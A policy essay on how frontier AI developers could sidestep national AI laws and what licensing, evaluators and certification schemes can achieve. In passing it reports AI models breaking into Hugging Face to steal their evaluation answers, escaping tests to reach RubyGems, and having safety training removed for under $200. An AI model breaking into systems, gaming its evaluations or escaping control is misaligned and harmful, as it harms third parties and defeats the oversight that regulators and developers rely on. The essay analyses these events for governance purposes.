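New York's RAISE Act will apply only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York State. It would not cover a model trained in Texas and used only in the developer's California offices. Few developers would go to that trouble over a law that mostly requires documents, but stricter laws would give them more reason to try. They also have more ways to avoid a law than a bookmaker had, because they can choose where to train a model, which countries to sell it in, whether to sell it at all and whether to publish it for anyone to copy.

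### Training in another country

Training a model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, but the people in charge of it can be on another continent. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies responded by renting those chips abroad. In March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data, and their employer rented about 300 servers there. By November, according to the Financial Times, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia.

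The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, acted against this on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it aims to stop companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to a company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles.

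Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip since 2023, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At 500 trillion useful operations a second each, 760 chips would take three days to reach the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ operations and ten months to reach the higher one of 10²⁵. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to train a small model. It cannot easily train a large one by splitting the work between data centres, because the agency adds together those that are networked to work as one.

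Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips.

Developers can evidently move training easily when a rule depends on where the chips are. But the Chinese companies were avoiding a limit on what they could buy, not a safety rule. The EU's AI Act applies to models on the EU market wherever they were trained, so a developer could not avoid it by training abroad. The new American rule is also harder to avoid, because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A company can move its headquarters too, as the Chinese start-up Manus did when it left for Singapore in 2025. But that is a bigger step than renting servers, and Beijing still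 reviewed Meta's later purchase of Manus.

### Withholding products from strict places

Several companies have launched AI products in Europe months after launching them elsewhere.

| Product | First launch | Reached the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | The Irish data protection regulator wanted more information on privacy |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | The same regulator asked Meta not to train on Europeans' posts yet |
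| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | An EU competition law might oblige Apple to open its system to rivals |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | None in detail |

All four arrived before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the companies' stated reasons concerned privacy and competition. Sora was also late in the UK, which has no AI statute. The delays are therefore poor evidence of how developers respond to safety rules.

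Staying out of a country is a weak kind of avoidance, because the company is still obeying that country's law. Regulators also gained something from the delays, since Google added privacy controls to Bard before its European launch and Meta's assistant launched there without most of its image features.

Staying out of a market matters more as a threat than in practice. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. Leaving the EU would cost a developer far more than leaving New York cost Kraken. If a company earned a fifth of its $20 billion in yearly revenue in the EU, it would lose about $330 million for each month away.

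### Keeping a model inside the company

Unlike a casino, which would earn nothing without customers, an AI developer can profit from a model it never sells, because the model can write the company's code and help train its successor. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It also cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones in early 2026.

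California's SB 53 covers internal use of a model but requires less public disclosure about it than about public release. Under the text reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so the public report on a new model is not due until outsiders can use it. A large developer's published framework must still explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The developer must also send the state summaries of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, but these are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

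SB 53 also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts only if it is catastrophic by the law's definition. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but not during a test designed to elicit deception. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation. Under these rules, California might not require developers to report a break-in like this.

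The RAISE Act has nearly the same requirements for internal use, with summaries due every three months. It also bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, only about 0.07% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. SB 53 has no express geographical limit, so it may apply to developers outside California.

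The EU's position is much less clear. The AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places "on the market", which seems to leave out a model that only its own staff use. Pistillo sets out the case for including it. The Act also covers AI systems, meaning models with the software around them, and a company can put a system into service by supplying it for its own use in the EU. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that a model built into such a system counts as being on the market. Models need this software to do any work, so developers rarely use one without it. On this reading, a company that gives a coding agent to its staff in Munich brings the underlying model under the Act.

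But the same recital exempts a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a research tool qualifies, although one that helps to build the next commercial model arguably does not. Coverage is also harder to establish if only staff in San Francisco use the agent, because its only connection with the EU may be a colleague in Europe reading its output. Pistillo finds the case for coverage persuasive on the whole but calls the question open.

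### The research exemption

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. One covers systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development work on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service.

Pistillo reads the first exemption narrowly, partly by comparison with the EU's chemicals law. That law counts work as scientific research if it uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, and it has a separate category for work aimed at developing a product. By analogy, a researcher who trains a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be exempt, but a company that uses a model to make its next model faster would not.

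Pistillo admits that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and a discovery about how to train models can end up in a product whatever its original purpose. EU data protection law also defines research more broadly, to include privately funded technological development. However, *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns academics that the Act can cover their work, even in the United States.

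The exemption for testing is now in dispute because the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, much as a virus might escape from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's blog report *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays their comments to Euronews.

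The official's comparison is sensible policy, but it doesn't fit the Act's text well. The Act's duties begin when a company puts a product on the market, and a model that breaks into a server has not been sold to anyone. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, similarly described the Act as "product legislation".

The Commission made a better argument to Soares, which is that a provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, starting with its large pre-training run. If a company later sells the model in Europe, regulators can ask whether it managed the risks properly during testing. This may be enough in OpenAI's case, because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was Sol, its flagship. The argument would not help with a model that the company never sold.

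The Commission has continued to seek information without settling the point. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office judged the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. Stanciuc reports that the office then asked for more information, including whether the break-ins had hit organisations based in the EU. Soares also describes an earlier case, in May 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report that the AI Act required.

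### Publishing the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its developer. Some developers publish their weights. A regulator can order a developer to stop distributing them, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies continued to circulate.

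Italy had the same problem with DeepSeek. By the time the chatbot disappeared from the Italian app stores, the company had published the weights of its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone use them, and other companies were soon offering the model on their own servers.

Meta has tried to keep its published weights out of Europe. In July 2024 it said it would withhold from the EU its models that handle both images and text, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The April 2025 licence for Llama 4 still denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the model, though Europeans could use products that others built with it. Such a licence deters companies with lawyers, but it will not stop individuals who can download the weights.

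Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, using one chip. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, far more than $200 buys. The original developer remains responsible for the original model, but there may be no provider responsible for the altered one.

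Most people will still use these models through a company. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each it needs about 671 gigabytes of memory, more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H100 chips. A regulator can act against a company that rents such servers to people in its jurisdiction. It has much less power over a criminal group that owns its server, or over someone running a smaller model on a laptop.

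There is little evidence that developers publish weights to escape regulation. Publishing gives up subscription income, and developers usually do it to attract outside programmers or to weaken a rival that sells access. The United States has also retreated from controlling weights. A January 2025 rule would have restricted exports of some unpublished weights, but the government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule on chips abolished that category of controls.

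### What a rule based on the customer's location can reach

The UK stopped losing gambling tax to Gibraltar when it began taxing operators based on where their customers were. The EU's rules for AI models work in much the same way, applying to models offered in the EU market.

| Developer's choice | Does a rule based on where customers live still apply? |
|---|---|
| Train in another country | Yes, if the developer sells to residents |
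| Stay out of the country | It has nothing to apply to, and the developer gives up the sales |
| Keep the model for internal use | Usually not, because there are no customers |
| Publish the weights | To companies that offer the model to residents, but not to people who run it themselves |

The rule worked for gambling partly because the harm falls mainly on gamblers and their households. A British regulator that protects British customers therefore deals with most of the gambling harm in Britain. Some harm crosses borders, as when Missouri residents drove to Kansas to bet, but only over short distances.

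Some harms from AI similarly fall on the user, as when a chatbot mishandles an Italian's personal data or encourages a child to self-harm, and the user's government can set conditions for the service. But a person in one country can also use a model to attack a hospital in another. Suppose a country has 2 per cent of a model's users and loses €100 million a year to fraud and hacking committed with the model worldwide. If criminals are spread across countries in the same way as other users and choose victims regardless of location, a rule that stopped all misuse by the country's own residents would save it about €2 million a year.

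The rule would do far more if the developer changed the model for everyone. Developers often do this because one model with one set of safeguards is cheaper than a separate version for each market. A European requirement could then protect people in countries with no rules. But the developer could instead apply a strict filter in Europe and a weaker one elsewhere, and the weaker one would not affect anyone the European regulator is responsible for protecting.

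The Hugging Face break-in is an extreme case, because the models that did the damage were still in testing. The laws of the place where the victim is located can sometimes cover such harm. Bot Mutiny reports that a non-profit has sued OpenAI over the break-in under California's computer crime law, and that OpenAI calls the suit meritless. Gori pointed out to Soares that the EU's product liability rules let a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will, and asked whether that should be a sufficient excuse. Lawsuits of this kind may compensate the victim, but only after the damage is done.

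### Whether safety rules move developers

Companies have often threatened to move because of regulation, and some have moved, but rarely because of safety rules. Manus left China amid disputes over American investment and technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's conversion into a more conventional business. OpenAI denied having such plans and later promised the state's attorney general that it would stay.

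OpenAI also warned in 2024 that SB 1047, the stricter Californian bill that Newsom vetoed, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Nobody can test that prediction because the bill never became law. SB 53 did become law, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. In November 2025 Anthropic announced data centres in Texas and New York, five months after New York's legislature passed a first version of the RAISE Act that could have blocked releases. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced offices in Munich in 2025, after the EU adopted the AI Act.

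The costs help to explain this. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so electricity that is two cents cheaper per kilowatt-hour saves about $175 million a year. A compliance team of 50 people at $500,000 each would cost $25 million, or about 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. The casino that moved from Britain to Gibraltar saved nearly 15 per cent of its revenue. A developer also needs investors who can supply billions of dollars and researchers who may not want to leave the San Francisco area.

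All of this evidence comes from light rules. A law that delayed a release by six months would cost a large developer far more than a compliance team does, and the developers have not yet faced such a law outside China. The evidence also leaves out companies that were never founded in Europe because of its laws, although American companies led the field before the AI Act existed.

Moving its headquarters would not help a developer much, because the EU's rules apply to anyone who sells there. Location matters more for internal models. The RAISE Act applies if a company operates its model partly in New York, and the argument for applying the AI Act to internal use depends heavily on that use taking place in the EU. A developer could reduce its exposure to both laws by giving its strongest model only to staff outside New York and the EU. It could do this without moving its headquarters or giving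 up any customers, and people outside the company might never find out.

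## What the history of licensing suggests for AI safety standards

A strict AI rule in one place protects people elsewhere only if other governments adopt it or developers apply it everywhere. Crypto, gambling and event contracts show how both conditions can fail.

### The Brussels effect

In 2023 Apple put USB-C sockets on new iPhones in every country, because the EU was about to require them and a separate European phone was not worth the cost. The law professor Anu Bradford named this spread of EU rules to other countries the Brussels effect. She expects it when a government has a large market, can enforce its rules, and sets stricter rules than other governments. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers, and companies must find it cheaper to sell one product than two.

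*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied these conditions to the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. It tentatively predicted that companies would sell some EU-compliant products outside Europe (a de facto effect) and that other governments would copy parts of the law (a de jure effect). The de facto effect is more likely when compliance changes a product early in its development, because a company that also wanted to sell a non-compliant version would have to maintain both from that point on.

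Suppose a developer earns $4 billion a year in the EU and $16 billion elsewhere. A European safeguard reduces revenue by 0.1 per cent wherever it applies, because some customers dislike it. Extending it to the rest of the world would cost $16 million a year. If maintaining a separate European version costs $50 million a year, the developer will use the safeguard everywhere. If the safeguard instead reduces revenue by 0.5 per cent, extending it would cost $80 million a year, so the developer will maintain a separate European version.

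Gambling sites can vary their product by country at almost no cost because operators already know where their customers live. They can apply the Dutch deposit checks only to Dutch players. A chatbot's content filters and age checks are nearly as easy to vary, and Meta launched its assistant in Europe without most of its image features. But a developer cannot secure a model's weights against theft only for Europe, and once it has tested a model for dangerous capabilities, the results apply everywhere. The EU's rules on security and testing are therefore more likely to change what developers do worldwide than its rules on how a model interacts with users.

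Other governments have copied the EU only loosely. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all the jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea add a numerical trigger. South Korea's safety duties start at 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's and ten times the EU's. Siegmann and Anderljung had mentioned a possible "California effect" on federal law, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft in Congress also matched California's definition of catastrophic risk. Governments can easily copy the topics a law covers without its penalties, as South Korea's maximum fine of about $20,000 suggests.

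### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's approval in place of its own. The EU and the United States do this for inspections of medicine factories, so European regulators can rely on an American inspector's report about a plant in Ohio. The arrangement began in 2017 but did not cover the whole EU until 2019, after US regulators had assessed each member state's inspectors.

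MiCA's passport came with no such assessment, and ESMA examined Malta's licensing only after a Maltese licence had become valid across the EU. When many authorities can each grant licences that the others must accept, at least one is likely to be too lenient, and applicants have good reason to find out which. If each of the EU's 27 member states had an independent 5 per cent chance of being too lenient, the chance of at least one lenient state would be 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75 per cent.

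Frontier AI companies have few home regulators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, so a European authority that recognised home-country oversight would mostly rely on a state that cannot stop a release. California also has an interest in these companies' success because it taxes them and their staff. Malta's law against enforcing foreign refund judgments on its gambling companies shows how far a government may go to protect an important industry.

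Regulators would give up less control if they recognised each other's test results but not each other's decisions. The EU could accept the UK AI Security Institute's tests of a model and still decide for itself whether Europeans may use it. The two would first have to agree on what the tests measure, and both would miss any danger the shared tests failed to detect.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country's oversight of its own developers met international standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country that stayed outside would spare its developers the cost of oversight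 but lose export markets, and this loss would grow as more countries joined. GovAI, a British research centre, compares the plan to the international bodies for aviation and shipping in its summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*.

The proposal also borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, whose members review one another's controls on money laundering. The task force puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey list", which makes foreign banks warier of them. It listed Malta in June 2021 and removed it a year later, after Malta improved its records of who owns companies and how it pursues tax evasion. By contrast, the European Commission began a legal procedure against Malta's gambling law in June 2025, but this has not yet changed the law.

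However, the task force has been gentler with powerful countries. Its 2016 review gave the United States the lowest possible grade on company ownership records, but the task force never put it on the grey list. A body that certified AI oversight would also have difficulty penalizing the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

Antigua's WTO case shows that trade pressure achieves little when a small country applies it to a large one. An import ban therefore needs the support of the biggest markets from the start. It would also have to treat domestic and foreign developers alike. The United States lost part of the Antigua case over unequal treatment, and a certified country that exempted its own developers could lose for the same reason.

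Enforcing the ban would be hard because customs officers cannot tell which AI model wrote a car's software. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods and few companies make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a treaty that would stop countries without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips. The treaty would also need to cover rented chips, since Chinese companies responded to American export controls by renting chips in Malaysia.

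### What compliance costs

A licence drives out firms that do not earn enough to cover its fixed cost, so its effect on AI depends on how high that cost is. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites published estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act costs up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17 per cent of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17 per cent to a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues. The study covered high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which typically cost about €170,000 to develop. It assumed that the company had not already met any of the requirements.

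Those figures are a poor guide to the cost of compliance for frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites estimates that a frontier training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, and that a single training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. For a $500 million programme, €400,000 is less than 0.1 per cent, while 17 per cent would be $85 million. The actual cost is probably between the two, since a frontier developer also has to pay for testing and security. A compliance team of 50 people, at $25 million a year, would add 5 per cent.

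Thresholds determine who has to pay. The table shows the estimated cost of renting enough chips for one training run at each threshold, assuming a chip does 500 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour.

| Computation | Chip rental | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations | About $110,000 | EU documentation and copyright duties |
| 10²⁵ operations | About $11 million | EU duties to assess and reduce systemic risk |
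| 10²⁶ operations | About $110 million | South Korea's safety duties; California's and New York's laws, mostly for developers with revenue above $500 million |

A company can therefore become subject to the EU's stricter rules for $11 million of computing, plus the cost of staff and failed experiments. California would exempt the same company. The EU's stricter rules will also cover smaller companies over time unless the Commission raises the threshold. If computing prices fall by 30 per cent a year, a training run that costs $11 million today will cost less than $2 million in five years.

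A threshold can also exempt a very capable model. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated the cost of renting chips for its V3 model's final training run at about $5.6 million, and outside estimates of the computation are about a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that nearly every major AI regulation assumes that capability comes mainly from larger pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Developers now also improve models through further training and by letting them reason for longer about each question. California's threshold includes the computation used in further training, but no training threshold includes the computation used to answer questions. The European Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the EU threshold, but it has to identify the model first.

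### Whether the leading developers want rules that exclude rivals

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. Critics have made the same charge about AI since May 2023, when Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear.

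Supporters of the rules reply that thresholds spare small firms. Altman told the same hearing that the rules should not burden small companies, and California's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The leading developers also disagree about regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and money linked to the two companies went to opposing sides in the 2026 elections. If regulation simply protected the leaders from competition, they should have wanted the same rules.

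However, the leaders' closest rivals are not exempt. A developer with $600 million in revenue would spend about 4 per cent of it on the $25 million compliance team, while one with $20 billion would spend about 0.1 per cent. The gap is too small to explain why Google or OpenAI leads the market, but it could matter to a company trying to catch up.

The history of the other industries suggests checking for regulatory capture in a law's terms as well as in who lobbied for it. New York has few online bookmakers because officials chose nine operators, and the exemption Tesla won in New Jersey covered only carmakers with a licence before 2014. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU do not limit the number of developers or reserve anything for existing ones. Either kind of term would be much better evidence of capture than a company's support for a law.

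### Who checks the developers

When Kalshi certifies that a new contract is lawful, it judges its own product against a law that Congress wrote. A frontier developer that publishes a safety framework and declares that its model complies is also judging its own product, but against a standard that it mostly wrote itself.

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett warn in *AI Certification* (2021) of two common failures. In one, a company displays a certificate without meeting its requirements. Full Tilt Poker had a licence from the Channel Island of Alderney while it was spending its players' deposits. In the other, companies meet the requirements but the scheme does not achieve its purpose. Licensed Dutch casinos check large deposits as the law requires, but many of the heaviest losers seem to play on unlicensed sites.

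Anthropic's safety reporting shows why an outside check is useful. Its August 2026 risk report covered the danger of AI speeding up its own development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

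Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In early 2026, METR gained access to companies' most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but the companies decided which private information METR could disclose. In September, after the break-ins by their models, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access similar to an employee's.

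Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal AI tools, along with company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

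Redactions limited what readers could check in the first big report. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about that evidence, which is still better than having only Anthropic's.

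In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The other two, Apollo Research and Transluce, published the most detailed terms.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on what it can publish |
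|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, similar access to Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI can ask for redactions |

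Apollo Research calls its right to explain the limits of its work essential in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Its terms, quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let Apollo use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication.

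According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Its full findings, including those on internal models, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If the most worrying behaviour appears in a model that OpenAI never releases, the public will not learn of it from Transluce's report.

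NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the programme fell well short of what Altman had promised. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like".

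Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. American bank examiners keep their findings secret, but they work for a regulator that can order the bank to change. The bank cannot choose them, restrict what they read or send them away. METR can publish much of what it finds, but it is at Anthropic by invitation and cannot order the company to change. An obvious improvement would be to send evaluators' unredacted reports to a regulator such as the EU's AI Office. The company would lose some secrecy, and might be less willing to cooperate while access is voluntary. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

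### Design choices and their costs

Regulators could review each other's work before they accept each other's approvals, as the Americans did with European medicine inspectors. ESMA's review of Malta came too late to stop the licence it criticised, and Malta could play down the criticism. A bad review therefore needs a consequence, such as a place on a grey list. Reviews also require scarce staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, so lending five to review another country's regulator would remove about 14 per cent of its staff.

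A government that introduces licensing also has to decide what existing firms may do while their applications are pending. Japan let Coincheck advertise for customers during its wait, and thieves then stole about $530 million from it. A ban on taking new customers would have reduced the damage. But the same ban in New York would have stopped Coinbase from taking new customers in a growing market for the 17 months before the regulator approved it. The EU's approach to AI partly avoids this problem by giving extra time to old models instead of to companies. Most customers will have moved to newer models before that time runs out, although people may still be running old ones whose weights are public.

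The power to suspend a product is a stronger threat than a fine, which a crypto exchange could often pay from the money it made by breaking the rules. Without that power, a disputed product can attract customers before the regulator decides, as event contracts can during a CFTC review. The AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model, but doing so would also hurt the model's users. Italy's ChatGPT block in 2023 briefly disrupted programmers' work, and companies now depend on AI far more. A regulator could reduce the harm by ordering a developer to go back to its previous model. The developer would then have to keep old models ready to run, and the order would not help if the danger came from a model used only internally.

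Cross-border incident reports would help regulators learn of dangers sooner. California, New York and the EU each set their own deadline and their own definition of a serious incident, so one break-in could require several reports or none. Aviation has a better system, in which the country where an accident happens notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built. The investigation aims to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. AI regulators could agree on one form and pass each report to the others. But sharing detailed reports more widely could teach others how to repeat a break-in. Companies may also report less if another country can fine them for what they admit. Protecting them from fines would encourage reporting but weaken the penalty for carelessness.

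### The case against licensing AI

A licence is useful only if the regulator knows what to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too immature for auditing. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders could verify or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and training may just have taught models to do well on the tests. Cotra wants companies to publish much more of their evidence so that standards can develop. A regulator that issued licences now would have to rely on its own judgement or the company's.

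Licences can also give false reassurance. FTX US held licences in many American states, and its customers still became creditors when it went bankrupt. The popularity of state lotteries suggests that people tend to trust products the state approves, so an AI licence could make users less careful with a model that nobody knows how to test.

Reviews could also take too long. A wait as long as Coinbase's 17 months for a New York licence would span several generations of AI models. Faster reviews would need many more expert staff, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. During a long review, people would go without a better model that might have helped them, and some would turn to models with published weights that no licence covers.

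Politicians may also misuse the power to license. China's filing system, the closest thing to a licence for AI, tests chatbots mainly on what they say, including about politics. Even without censorship, a regulator's view can change with the government, as the CFTC's did on event contracts. A president who could withhold a developer's licence could put strong pressure on the company to cooperate on unrelated matters.

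Opponents of licensing can point to liability, which lets victims sue a developer without requiring advance approval of its models, and to disclosure laws such as California's, which let outsiders criticise a company's safety work. But lawsuits come after the harm, and a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. If it has $20 billion in assets and its model causes $100 billion in damage, the victims recover at most a fifth, and the company has too little reason to prevent the rest.

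Waiting for better science also gives companies time to build a following that makes them harder to regulate. New York tried to cap Uber when it already had thousands of cars and loyal riders, and sports contracts became an industry before the CFTC wrote rules for them. ChatGPT already has more than a billion users, so a government that wanted to suspend it would face far more opposition than New York did.

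Cotra's objection is strongest against a licence that certifies a model as safe. LedgerX's conditions were easier to check, because officials could count the customers' money every day. A regulator could also check whether a developer protects its weights from theft, actually ran the tests it published and reports incidents on time. A licence with only those conditions would still exclude some careless developers. It would not show that a model was safe, although many customers would probably assume it did.
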